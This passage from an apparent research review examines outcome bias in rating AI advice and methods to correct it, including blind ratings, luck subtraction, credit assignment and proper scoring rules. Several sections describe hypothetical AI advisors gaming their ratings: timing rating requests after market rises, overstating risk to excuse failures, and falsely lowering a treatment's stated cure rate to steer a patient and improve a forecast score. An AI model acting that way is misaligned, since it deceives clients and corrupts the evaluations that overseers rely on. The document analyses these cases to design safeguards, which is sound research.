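Agents understood this. When they could decide whether the principal saw the die early, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When revealing a win cost 25 cents, 64% paid. To keep a loss hidden, 40% passed up 25 cents. Revealing a win lowered the punishment by 44 cents, while revealing a loss made no significant difference.

An AI advisor that could choose when to ask for a rating might similarly learn to ask investors in the week after the market rises. A developer can prevent this by fixing the date of each request when the advisor gives the advice.

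### Keeping the outcome from the rater

The best-supported remedy is to collect the rating before anyone knows the outcome. In Loewenfeld's experiment in Toulouse, principals who decided on the bonus without knowing the result responded far more to the quality of the choice than those who knew it. But Liang and colleagues found that a client's early rating can reward false promises, so the client is often the wrong person to give it.

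A second rater can give a blind rating even years later, but needs the facts the advisor could have used, such as the shop's product list or the client's medical records. Without them, a confident falsehood may impress the second rater as much as it impressed the client.

Outcomes can leak to a second rater in several ways. The client may return to the same conversation and mention what happened, or an employee who knows the outcome may summarise the case and emphasise the warning signs. The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If a developer sends reviewers only conversations that led to complaints, the reviewers know that every one ended badly. Mixing in an equal number of similar conversations without complaints removes that clue.

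Asking reviewers to guess the outcome is a rough test of whether information about it has leaked to them. Even without a leak, they may guess better than chance because bad advice fails more often, so the test works best on cases where the advisor gave nearly identical advice.

### Using records from the time of the decision

Raters have less room to revise the odds in hindsight when the record states them, as the expert's estimate did in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story. For AI advice, the transcript already records what the advisor said, but it may not include the documents the system could read or the system's estimate of the risk. The developer should keep those too.

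Brownback and Kuhn's principals had a perfect record and were still swayed by the outcome. Principals might do better if the record also showed clearly which results the agent could have prevented. *Outcome bias* (Brownback, 2023) is a registered experiment on this. The principal always wins if an eight-sided die lands on 1 or 2 and always loses on 7 or 8. The agent can pay to make 3, 4, 5 and 6 winning numbers. Some principals see one roll of the die, while others first learn whether the result was within the agent's control. If principals who learn this still punish agents for a 7 or 8, confusion is a less likely explanation than anger. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

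### Helping raters who already know

Showing raters both possible outcomes seems to help some of them, including most of the people who compared Kneer and Skoczeń's two farmers side by side. But Baron and Hershey's students and Loewenfeld's principals still responded to luck when they judged the same choice with different outcomes, and so did Brownback and Kuhn's third parties, who each judged 16 combinations of effort and luck.

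Agreeing on a standard beforehand isn't enough to keep raters from being swayed by the outcome. *Good decision vs. good results* (2020) reports a Heidelberg experiment in which investors reacted to luck even though they had requested a strategy.

Warnings have generally not prevented outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study showed it despite a reminder to judge the physician's thinking, and so did the people in the replication who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

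Asking raters for reasons is more promising. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct were less prone to hindsight bias. This fits an explanation quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, that people looking for the cause of an event concentrate on facts that point towards it and give little weight to the rest. A rater who has to explain how the advice could have ended differently must consider those other facts. But the experiment tested judgments of probability, and a rater can judge the odds correctly and still blame the advisor for a bad outcome.

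Letting raters revise their ratings has also had limited success. It didn't stop the principals in Loewenfeld's later online experiments from rewarding the worse lottery. A rater who revises a blind rating may stay close to the first number. That would reduce the effect of luck, but it could keep the rater from correcting the score enough when the outcome shows that a claim was false.

### Hindsight in court

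Courts have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers, because a negligence trial usually begins after something has gone wrong. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured the effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants attended an imaginary hearing about whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Others read parallel evidence as jurors after a flood, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Another group of jurors received instructions meant to counter hindsight bias, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from the other jurors'.

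Since instructions work poorly, some legal rules withhold information instead. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs the defendant made after an accident to prove negligence. Brownback and Kuhn point to the collateral source rule, which in most American states keeps jurors from learning whether someone has already compensated the victim. But courts can't hide the injury from jurors who have to set damages for it.

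The **business judgment rule** limits what judges may review. American courts generally won't hold directors liable for a business decision that went badly if they made it in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to protect the directors of Trans Union because they had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting with little information, even though the buyer was offering well above the market price.

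A developer could write similar instructions for raters. The questionnaire would ask whether the advisor checked the important facts, asked about the client's circumstances and stated the main risks, rather than whether the advice was good. Specific questions reduce the outcome's effect on the answers, but hindsight can still affect which risks raters consider important. With such questions, an advisor can also score well by following the procedure and then recommending the wrong thing. If raters reward every warning, the advisor will learn to add more warnings.

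The law doesn't always try to ignore luck. Brownback and Kuhn note that Oregon's minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder, though the only difference between the crimes may be that the attacker missed. A legislature can choose to punish harm as well as intent, but a developer who wants to measure the quality of advice has no such reason to count luck.

### Are AI judges less biased?

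Many developers now use language models as judges. Because these models learn from text written by people, they may have learned to judge by results too, even though they have no money at stake. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, not including outcome bias, and found biased answers in 18% to 57% of cases.

The nearest evidence comes from a 2024 replication of Kneer and Skoczeń's work on legal responsibility, which used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Nakayashiki reports that hindsight effects were much larger in the models than in people. These models may be a poor guide to current ones.

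Newer models did better in a test of hindsight bias reported in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. Models estimated how likely each result was, first without being told what had happened and then, in a separate session, after being given the result and asked to ignore it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates on average when told the result, whereas people usually give higher ones.

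The instruction to set the result aside seems to lower the models' estimates. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher, and those of one Gemini setting were 0.9 points higher. The lower estimates may reflect overcorrection, but Jhang doesn't establish the cause, and the situations are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The test also covered only probability estimates, so a model could pass it and still rate a physician lower for an unlucky outcome.

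Other experiments suggest that a model can have the facts and still give a result too much weight. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias, meaning that a judge may ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct.

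Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons from luck also tested two remedies. The first added three sentences to the lesson-writing instructions, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The second used one set of instructions for both successes and failures, and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

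| Model | Standard instructions | With note on decision quality | Same instructions after any result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

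Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this situation, even with the standard instructions. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". Models differ enough that a developer should test the model it plans to use as a judge, and test any warning on that model too.

None of these experiments had a current model rate the quality of a decision with the odds stated and only luck varying, as Baron and Hershey had people do. A developer could easily run that test by giving a model hundreds of new cases and changing only the ending of each. The cases would need to be new because a model may recognise Baron and Hershey's bypass operation from psychology papers and give the textbook answer.

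AI judges have one practical advantage over people, who can't forget an outcome on request. A developer can open a fresh session and leave the outcome out. Earlier scores should also be left out, since a score in the model's context can influence the next one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) investigates this problem.

### How to check a set of ratings for outcome bias

A developer who already has ratings from people who knew the outcome can check how much luck affected them. The check compares cases with the same blind rating and asks whether chance alone predicts the later rating. If raters respond to outcomes in a straight line, the formula for ratings given after the outcome simplifies to

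R = q + λ × luck

Cases with the same blind rating should have about the same q, so the slope of the later rating against luck estimates λ. Suppose raters add one point for every $1,000 that advice is worth on average. If clients who by chance ended up $2,000 below expectation rate the same advice 0.6 points lower than clients who got the expected result, λ is about 0.6/2 = 0.3.

The developer needs a measure of luck that is unrelated to the quality of the advice, and success or failure usually depends partly on that quality. Suppose blind raters gave 200 pieces of advice the same score but missed a factual error in half of them. The sound advice succeeds 80% of the time and the faulty advice 50%. Clients later discover every error and rate sound advice 4 and faulty advice 2, whatever the outcome. The average rating is then 3.2 after a success and 2.6 after a failure, even though no client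 has outcome bias.

Better measures come from events that the advisor could neither predict nor influence. The developer could use the whole market's movement in the following month for advice to hold a broad mix of shares, and the result of the draw for advice to apply for a visa awarded by lottery. If ratings typically vary by one point, the developer would need about 390 ratings in each group to detect a gap of 0.2 points between lucky and unlucky clients, by the usual statistical standards.

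Hindsight simulation makes the check easier because the developer controls the chance events. The developer can show half the raters a future in which the bypass patient survives and the other half a future in which he dies, with everything else the same. If raters have all the relevant information the advisor had, any gap between the two groups' ratings larger than chance variation is outcome bias.

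The developer should estimate the effects of good and bad luck separately. A larger effect of bad luck would suggest that the ratings reward hedging, while a larger effect of good luck would suggest that they reward gambling. Separate estimates for health, money and other subjects are useful too, because opposite effects could cancel out in the overall figure.

Luck can also affect which clients submit a rating. Suppose a risky recommendation is equally likely to turn out well and earn a 5 or turn out badly and earn a 3. If every client replied, it would average 4. But if 60% of the unlucky clients reply and only 30% of the lucky ones do, the average falls to about 3.7, and a safe recommendation that always earns a 4 looks better. Comparing the reply rates of lucky and unlucky clients would reveal this bias.

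## How can judgments made before and after the outcome be combined?

Someone who rates advice without knowing the outcome isn't influenced by luck, but can miss consequences that appear only later. Rating the advice afterwards takes those consequences into account, but also lets luck affect the rating. A developer who collects both ratings can use each to correct the other.

Suppose an AI system advises a client to put $20,000 into a share fund for a year instead of a savings account. The fund follows the market, which has an 80% chance of earning her $3,000 and a 20% chance of losing her $4,500. The average gain is $1,500, while the savings account pays a guaranteed $600. The fund also takes a $1,000 sales charge, which the AI system could have found in the fund's documents but didn't mention. After the charge, the client ends the year $2,000 ahead or $5,500 behind, an average gain of $500.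 Counting only money, the savings account is slightly better.

The correct value of the advice is $500. A blind rater who sees the conversation and the market's record, but not the fund's documents, values it at $1,500. The client finds out about the charge, but if she judges the advice by her own result, she values it at $2,000 after a good year and −$5,500 after a bad one.

### Weighting by precision

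The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

combined rating = (1 − w) × blind rating + w × outcome

w = B² / (B² + L²)

B is the typical error of a blind rating and L is the typical size of the luck, both measured as standard deviations. This weight gives the smallest average squared error if the blind rating's error and the luck are unrelated and each averages zero over many pieces of advice.

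For the share fund, L is $3,000. If blind ratings of such advice are typically off by $1,000, the outcome should get a weight of 1,000²/(1,000² + 3,000²) = 0.10. The combined rating is then $1,550 after a good year and $800 after a bad one. A single outcome adds little information, since it reduces the typical error only from $1,000 to about $950.

With 25 similar cases, the luck in the average outcome shrinks to 30/√25 = 6. The weight on the outcomes rises to 100/(100 + 36), or about 0.74, and the typical error falls to about 5. This assumes that the blind raters all make the same error, for example because none of them knows about the charge. If their errors are unrelated, averaging 25 blind ratings reduces the error to 2, and the weight on the outcomes is still 0.10.

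w is an outcome weight, like λ, so a rater who gives the outcome some weight isn't necessarily biased. The correct weight is zero when the rater already knows the odds and payoffs, as Loewenfeld's principals did.

Precision weighting fails if the same chance events affect all the cases. Twenty-five clients who buy the fund in the same year all face the same market, so their average result is as uncertain as a single client's. Even with 25 clients in unrelated years, the combined rating would average about $765, still above the savings account. It would take more than 81 such years to bring it below $600. The method suits surgery better, because one patient's luck is mostly unrelated to the next patient's.

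It also fails if the weights depend on the results. Suppose 80 clients gain $2,000 each and 20 lose $5,500 each, and an evaluator decides afterwards that the losses are less reliable and gives them half the weight. The average rises from $500 to about $1,170. Kim and Sandholm (2026) prove in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that weights related to the results generally bias an average. When they weighted poker hands by the uncertainty of each estimate, they needed 43% fewer hands for the same precision, and the estimated bias was small.

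### Subtracting luck

If a developer can measure the luck, subtracting it is more effective:

adjusted rating = R − β(y − expected y)

R is the rating given afterwards, y is a result that depends on chance, and β is how much the rating changes for each unit of luck. For the share fund, y can be the market earnings before the charge, which average $1,500. The client rates the advice by her own result, so β is 1.

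- After a good year: 2,000 − (3,000 − 1,500) = $500
- After a bad year: −5,500 − (−4,500 − 1,500) = $500

Both ratings are correct after a single year, because the market explains all of the luck and none of the charge.

The choice of y is crucial. Suppose the developer uses the client's own result as y, with a forecast of $1,500 from someone who doesn't know about the charge. For the bad year, the calculation gives −5,500 − (−5,500 − 1,500) = $1,500, which is just the forecast. The subtraction has removed the charge along with the luck.

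β also has to match the rater. A client with an outcome weight of 0.3 who knows about the charge would rate the advice 500 + 0.3 × (−6,000) = −$1,300 after the bad year. With β at 0.3, the adjusted rating is $500. With β at 1, it is $4,700, so bad luck would improve the AI system's rating. The best β is the slope of ratings against luck, or Cov(R, y)/Var(y). The subtraction then leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between R and y. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% remains, and the developer needs about a fifth as many ratings.

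Poker researchers use this method because the cards can hide even large differences in skill. In 2015, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands it was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) subtracts the effect of each chance event. If a card raises a player's expected winnings from 10 chips to 25, for example, it subtracts 15 from the final result. It does the same for a player's random choices if the player's strategy is known. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation by about 68%, so researchers needed only a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

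The AIVAT adjustment can change whether a poker player appears to have won or lost. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the program Pluribus lost 0.07 big blinds per hand, but its adjusted result was a gain of 0.048 per hand.

Burch and colleagues prove that their corrections average zero even if the estimates of expected winnings are poor, because everyone knows the probability of each card. Nobody knows the market's probabilities that exactly. If the market earns $1,500 in an average year but the developer believes it earns $2,500, every adjusted rating of the fund will be $1,000 too high.

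Researchers use the adjustment to compare language models at poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a strong poker program. After adjustment, GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, while the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 adjusted hands on this benchmark give about as precise an estimate as 150,000 unadjusted ones. That is a thirtyfold reduction in the number of hands needed, whereas Provost and colleagues report a tenfold reduction.

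Football analysts do something similar with **expected goals**, which give each shot a probability of scoring based on details such as its distance and angle. Players score about one in ten chances rated 0.1 (*Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, 2024). *Beyond Expected Goals* (2025) cites evidence that expected goals predict future goals better than past goals do. *Leicester's Tale* (2026) uses expected goals to re-examine Leicester City's surprise league title in 2016.

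If a team has ten chances, each with an estimated 0.1 probability of a goal, it has one expected goal even if it scores none. An analyst who treats the missing goal as bad luck will credit the team with it. But if the team's strikers shoot badly, the analyst has excused a lack of skill, just as the developer excused the sales charge by using the client's own result as y.

### Credit for a decision during training

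Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract an expected result too. They credit an action with the difference between the result and a *baseline*, which is what the system could expect beforehand. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, improve the baseline with information that arrives later:

credit = result − expected result, given the situation and later information

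In one example, Alice plays football badly with children she has just met, but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Alice didn't know how good Megan was, so she expected to win half the time, and her baseline was 0. An ordinary algorithm would give a credit of 1 to everything she did, including her mistakes. If teams with Megan win 90% of their games, a baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is 0.8, and Alice's actions get a credit of only 0.2.

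The baseline can include later information only if the action didn't affect it. The market's fall can be included because the advice didn't cause it. But if the client panicked and sold at the lowest price because the AI system hadn't warned her that shares can fall, the sale must be left out. Including it would excuse the AI system for a loss it helped to cause.

This separation is hard to get right. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small test in which an agent's first action leads either to a task where its last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. None of the prominent earlier methods they tested, including the one by Mesnard and colleagues, assigned all the credit correctly. Their own method, which passed the test, replays what happened with some actions replaced, keeps the original chance events wherever the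 situation is still the same, and divides the difference in reward among the actions. They have tried it only in small, simple environments.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts hindsight credit to language models that carry out long tasks. The method compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks given the result. In the earlier example, half of all advisors were careful but 62% of the successful ones were, so the ratio for being careful would be about 1.2. To estimate the later probability, the method tells the model the result and asks it to judge the action. This could bring hindsight bias back if the model exaggerates how much the action mattered.

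*GraphHCA* (2026) avoids that question by estimating the chance of success from each situation with data pooled from many attempts. It credits a step with the change in the logarithm of that chance, so a step that raises the chance from 40% to 80% gets log 2, or about 0.69, whether or not that attempt succeeds. But if luck moved the agent into the better situation, the step would still get the credit.

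### Values from afterwards, probabilities from beforehand

Someone who has lived with a result knows how good or bad it was, but is a poor judge of how likely it was. A developer can therefore divide the work. Clients say afterwards how good their results were, and forecasts made beforehand supply the probabilities:

rating = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Each v is the value clients place on one possible result, and each p is the probability of that result if the client follows the advice. For the share fund, the rating is 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × (−5,500) = $500. The charge is included because clients report what they actually received.

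Clients can also report harm that nobody anticipated. Suppose the clients who lost $5,500 had to postpone retirement and say this was as bad for them as losing $8,000 would have been for the other clients. The rating then falls to 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × (−8,000) = $0.

This method also corrects for unequal reply rates. At the reply rates from the earlier example, 60% for unlucky clients and 30% for lucky ones, 12 unlucky and 24 lucky clients out of 100 would answer, and their results would average −$500. Weighting the same answers by the forecast probabilities still gives an average of $500.

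Decision theory similarly separates beliefs from desires. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* argues that a score based only on outcomes ignores how the decision maker's situation shaped both.

The method depends on good forecasts. If the forecaster gives the market a 95% chance of rising, the fund's rating is $1,625. Clients also have to rate the result rather than the advice, which may be difficult for someone angry about a broken promise. If a possible disaster is so rare that no client has experienced it, the developer will have to estimate its value some other way.

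### Averaging over simulated outcomes

Hindsight simulation can reduce luck if raters see many simulated futures instead of one:

rating = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Each R is a rating given after one simulated outcome. If raters report the client's result in dollars, a single rating has a typical error of $3,000, and the average of 100 ratings has a typical error of $300. It takes 900 ratings to reduce the error to $100, which is still as large as the difference between the fund and the savings account.

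Simulating more futures can't correct errors in the simulation. With accurate odds, the average approaches $500 if the simulation includes the charge, but $1,500 if it leaves the charge out.

Liang and colleagues address a different problem, the advisor's possible influence on the simulation. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that a false claim about a product can't change how the product performs in the simulation. They argue that this works even if the advisor's own model runs the simulation. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but the advisor gains nothing by misleading the client.

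Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated conversations to train an assistant for writing, programming and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and continues the conversation after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the expected score of the whole conversation, which depends on how well the task turned out, how engaging the assistant was and how much the user had to read and write. In the writing task, looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than rewarding the immediate reply.

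In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The main uncertainty was what the user would say next, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles luck in investments or surgery.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem of cut-offs. If raters report only whether the client finished the year ahead, the savings account scores 100% and the fund 80%, even if the fund has no sales charge. To avoid this, the developer can ask for values on a numerical scale, or show each rater a summary of all the possible futures and ask for one rating.

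### Scoring the advisor's probabilities

A developer can also have the AI system state probabilities and check them against what happens. A **proper scoring rule** gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability the forecaster actually believes. The Brier score is one example. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says s, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

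The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from luck. The second is zero only if s equals p. If the market has an 80% chance of rising, a forecast of 80% has an expected error of 0.16, while a forecast of 95% has an expected error of about 0.18.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly small language model trained this way. The model forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using news from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts gave an average error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's larger o1 model and 0.151 for the market's prices.

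Turtel and colleagues also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation leads to overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share fell to 7.9%, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched languages.

Developers can score confidence in factual answers too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. They tested it on questions that require several facts, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs missing. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

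Their reward wouldn't work with every proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward would be 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0 under either penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded penalty.

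More recent forecasting systems use similar rewards. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score, which is safe there because the model only forecasts and gets no extra reward for being correct. A separate system with access to later information determines what happened. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent to search for evidence before it forecasts Polymarket questions, and hides the market's prices so that the agent can't copy them.

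However, a forecast's score doesn't measure the quality of the advice that comes with it. Suppose the AI system gives the market an 80% chance of rising, and its forecast is scored as one minus the squared error. The forecast scores 0.96 if the market rises and 0.36 if it falls, whether or not the system mentions the sales charge. A developer can use a proper scoring rule to train the system to forecast accurately, then combine its forecasts with the values that clients report.

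### When the advisor supplies its own forecasts

All these methods become unreliable if the AI system can influence the forecasts used to judge it. The main danger is that it will overstate risk to excuse its failures. Suppose a developer weights ratings by precision and asks the AI system how much luck to expect. If it says 100 instead of 30, the weight of 25 independent outcomes falls from 0.74 to 0.20. The fund's combined rating then rises from about $765 to $1,300, because the results that would reveal the charge now get little weight.

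An AI system can also earn a higher rating by overstating risk if the developer rewards results that beat the forecast. If it puts the chance of a fall at 50% instead of 20%, it predicts an average loss of $1,750. Clients still gain $500 on average, so their results beat the forecast by an average of $2,250. With luck subtraction, the system would instead benefit from exaggerating the market's prospects, since each extra dollar of expected gain raises its adjusted rating by a dollar.

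Kim and Sandholm chose their estimates of expected winnings after seeing the Pluribus hands. For every player, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that the player had won using one set of estimates, and that the same player had lost using another. To prevent this, they propose fixing the estimates before looking at the results.

A proper scoring rule discourages false forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect which result anyone sees. In a medical version of an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. An AI system states both chances, and the patient takes the treatment with the higher stated chance. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

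If the AI system is honest, the patient chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A cures only 20%, the patient chooses B, whose failure is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. Nobody finds out that A would have worked half the time. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the more general point that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honesty when people see only the result of the option they chose.

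One remedy is to choose every option some of the time, so that a false forecast about any of them can lower the forecaster's score. That may be acceptable for product recommendations, but a hospital can't operate on patients at random to discourage an AI system from making false forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead designs scores that offset an expert's own interest in the decision, but the developer would have to know what that interest is.

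Hudson proposes having two AI systems make forecasts and scoring each by how much more accurate its forecasts are than the other's. If the patient takes the more predictable treatment, the outcome is easier for both systems to forecast, so neither gains an advantage by steering the choice. In a simple simulated environment, training models with this score improved forecasts and decisions and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proofs assume that both systems have the true probabilities, which they often won't in medicine.

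*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommendation against an independently observed result, whether or not the client follows it. This works for the share fund, whose price is public, but not for an operation the patient declined. A simpler protection is to take the forecasts from another source, such as a hospital's records or a separate model that isn't given the advice, and to store them before the outcome.

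### Comparing the methods

The table shows each method applied to the share fund, assuming accurate forecasts from an independent source. The fund's correct value is $500, and the savings account is worth $600.

| Method | Rating of the advice to buy the fund | Rated above the savings account? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rating alone | $1,500 | Yes |
| One client's outcome alone | $2,000 after a gain, −$5,500 after a loss | After a gain |
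| Precision weighting, one client | $1,550 after a gain, $800 after a loss | Yes |
| Precision weighting, 25 clients in unrelated years | About $765 on average | Usually |
| Luck subtraction, using the market | $500 after either result | No |
| Later values with earlier probabilities | $500 | No |
| Many simulated outcomes, charge included | About $500 | No |
| Many simulated outcomes, charge left out | About $1,500 | Yes |
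| Proper scoring rule | Forecast scores 0.96 after a gain, 0.36 after a loss | It doesn't compare them |

Luck subtraction works well here because the market's movement is public and the fund follows it exactly. Medicine rarely has such a measure. When a patient dies in a bypass operation, no index shows how much bad luck contributed. A developer could instead combine the hospital's death rate with the values that patients and their families place on the possible results. If the operation is common, precision weighting can then correct the rating as more outcomes come in.

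Researchers have tested some of these methods on AI systems, but mostly not on advice about risky decisions. The closest tests are Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments and Wu and colleagues' training of a writing assistant, which both used simulated outcomes. Researchers have also used proper scoring rules to train models to forecast events and answer factual questions. They have used luck subtraction to measure how well language models play poker, and the related credit methods to train agents in games and long tasks. Precision weighting and the combination of later values with earlier probabilities are still only proposals for rating an AI system's advice.
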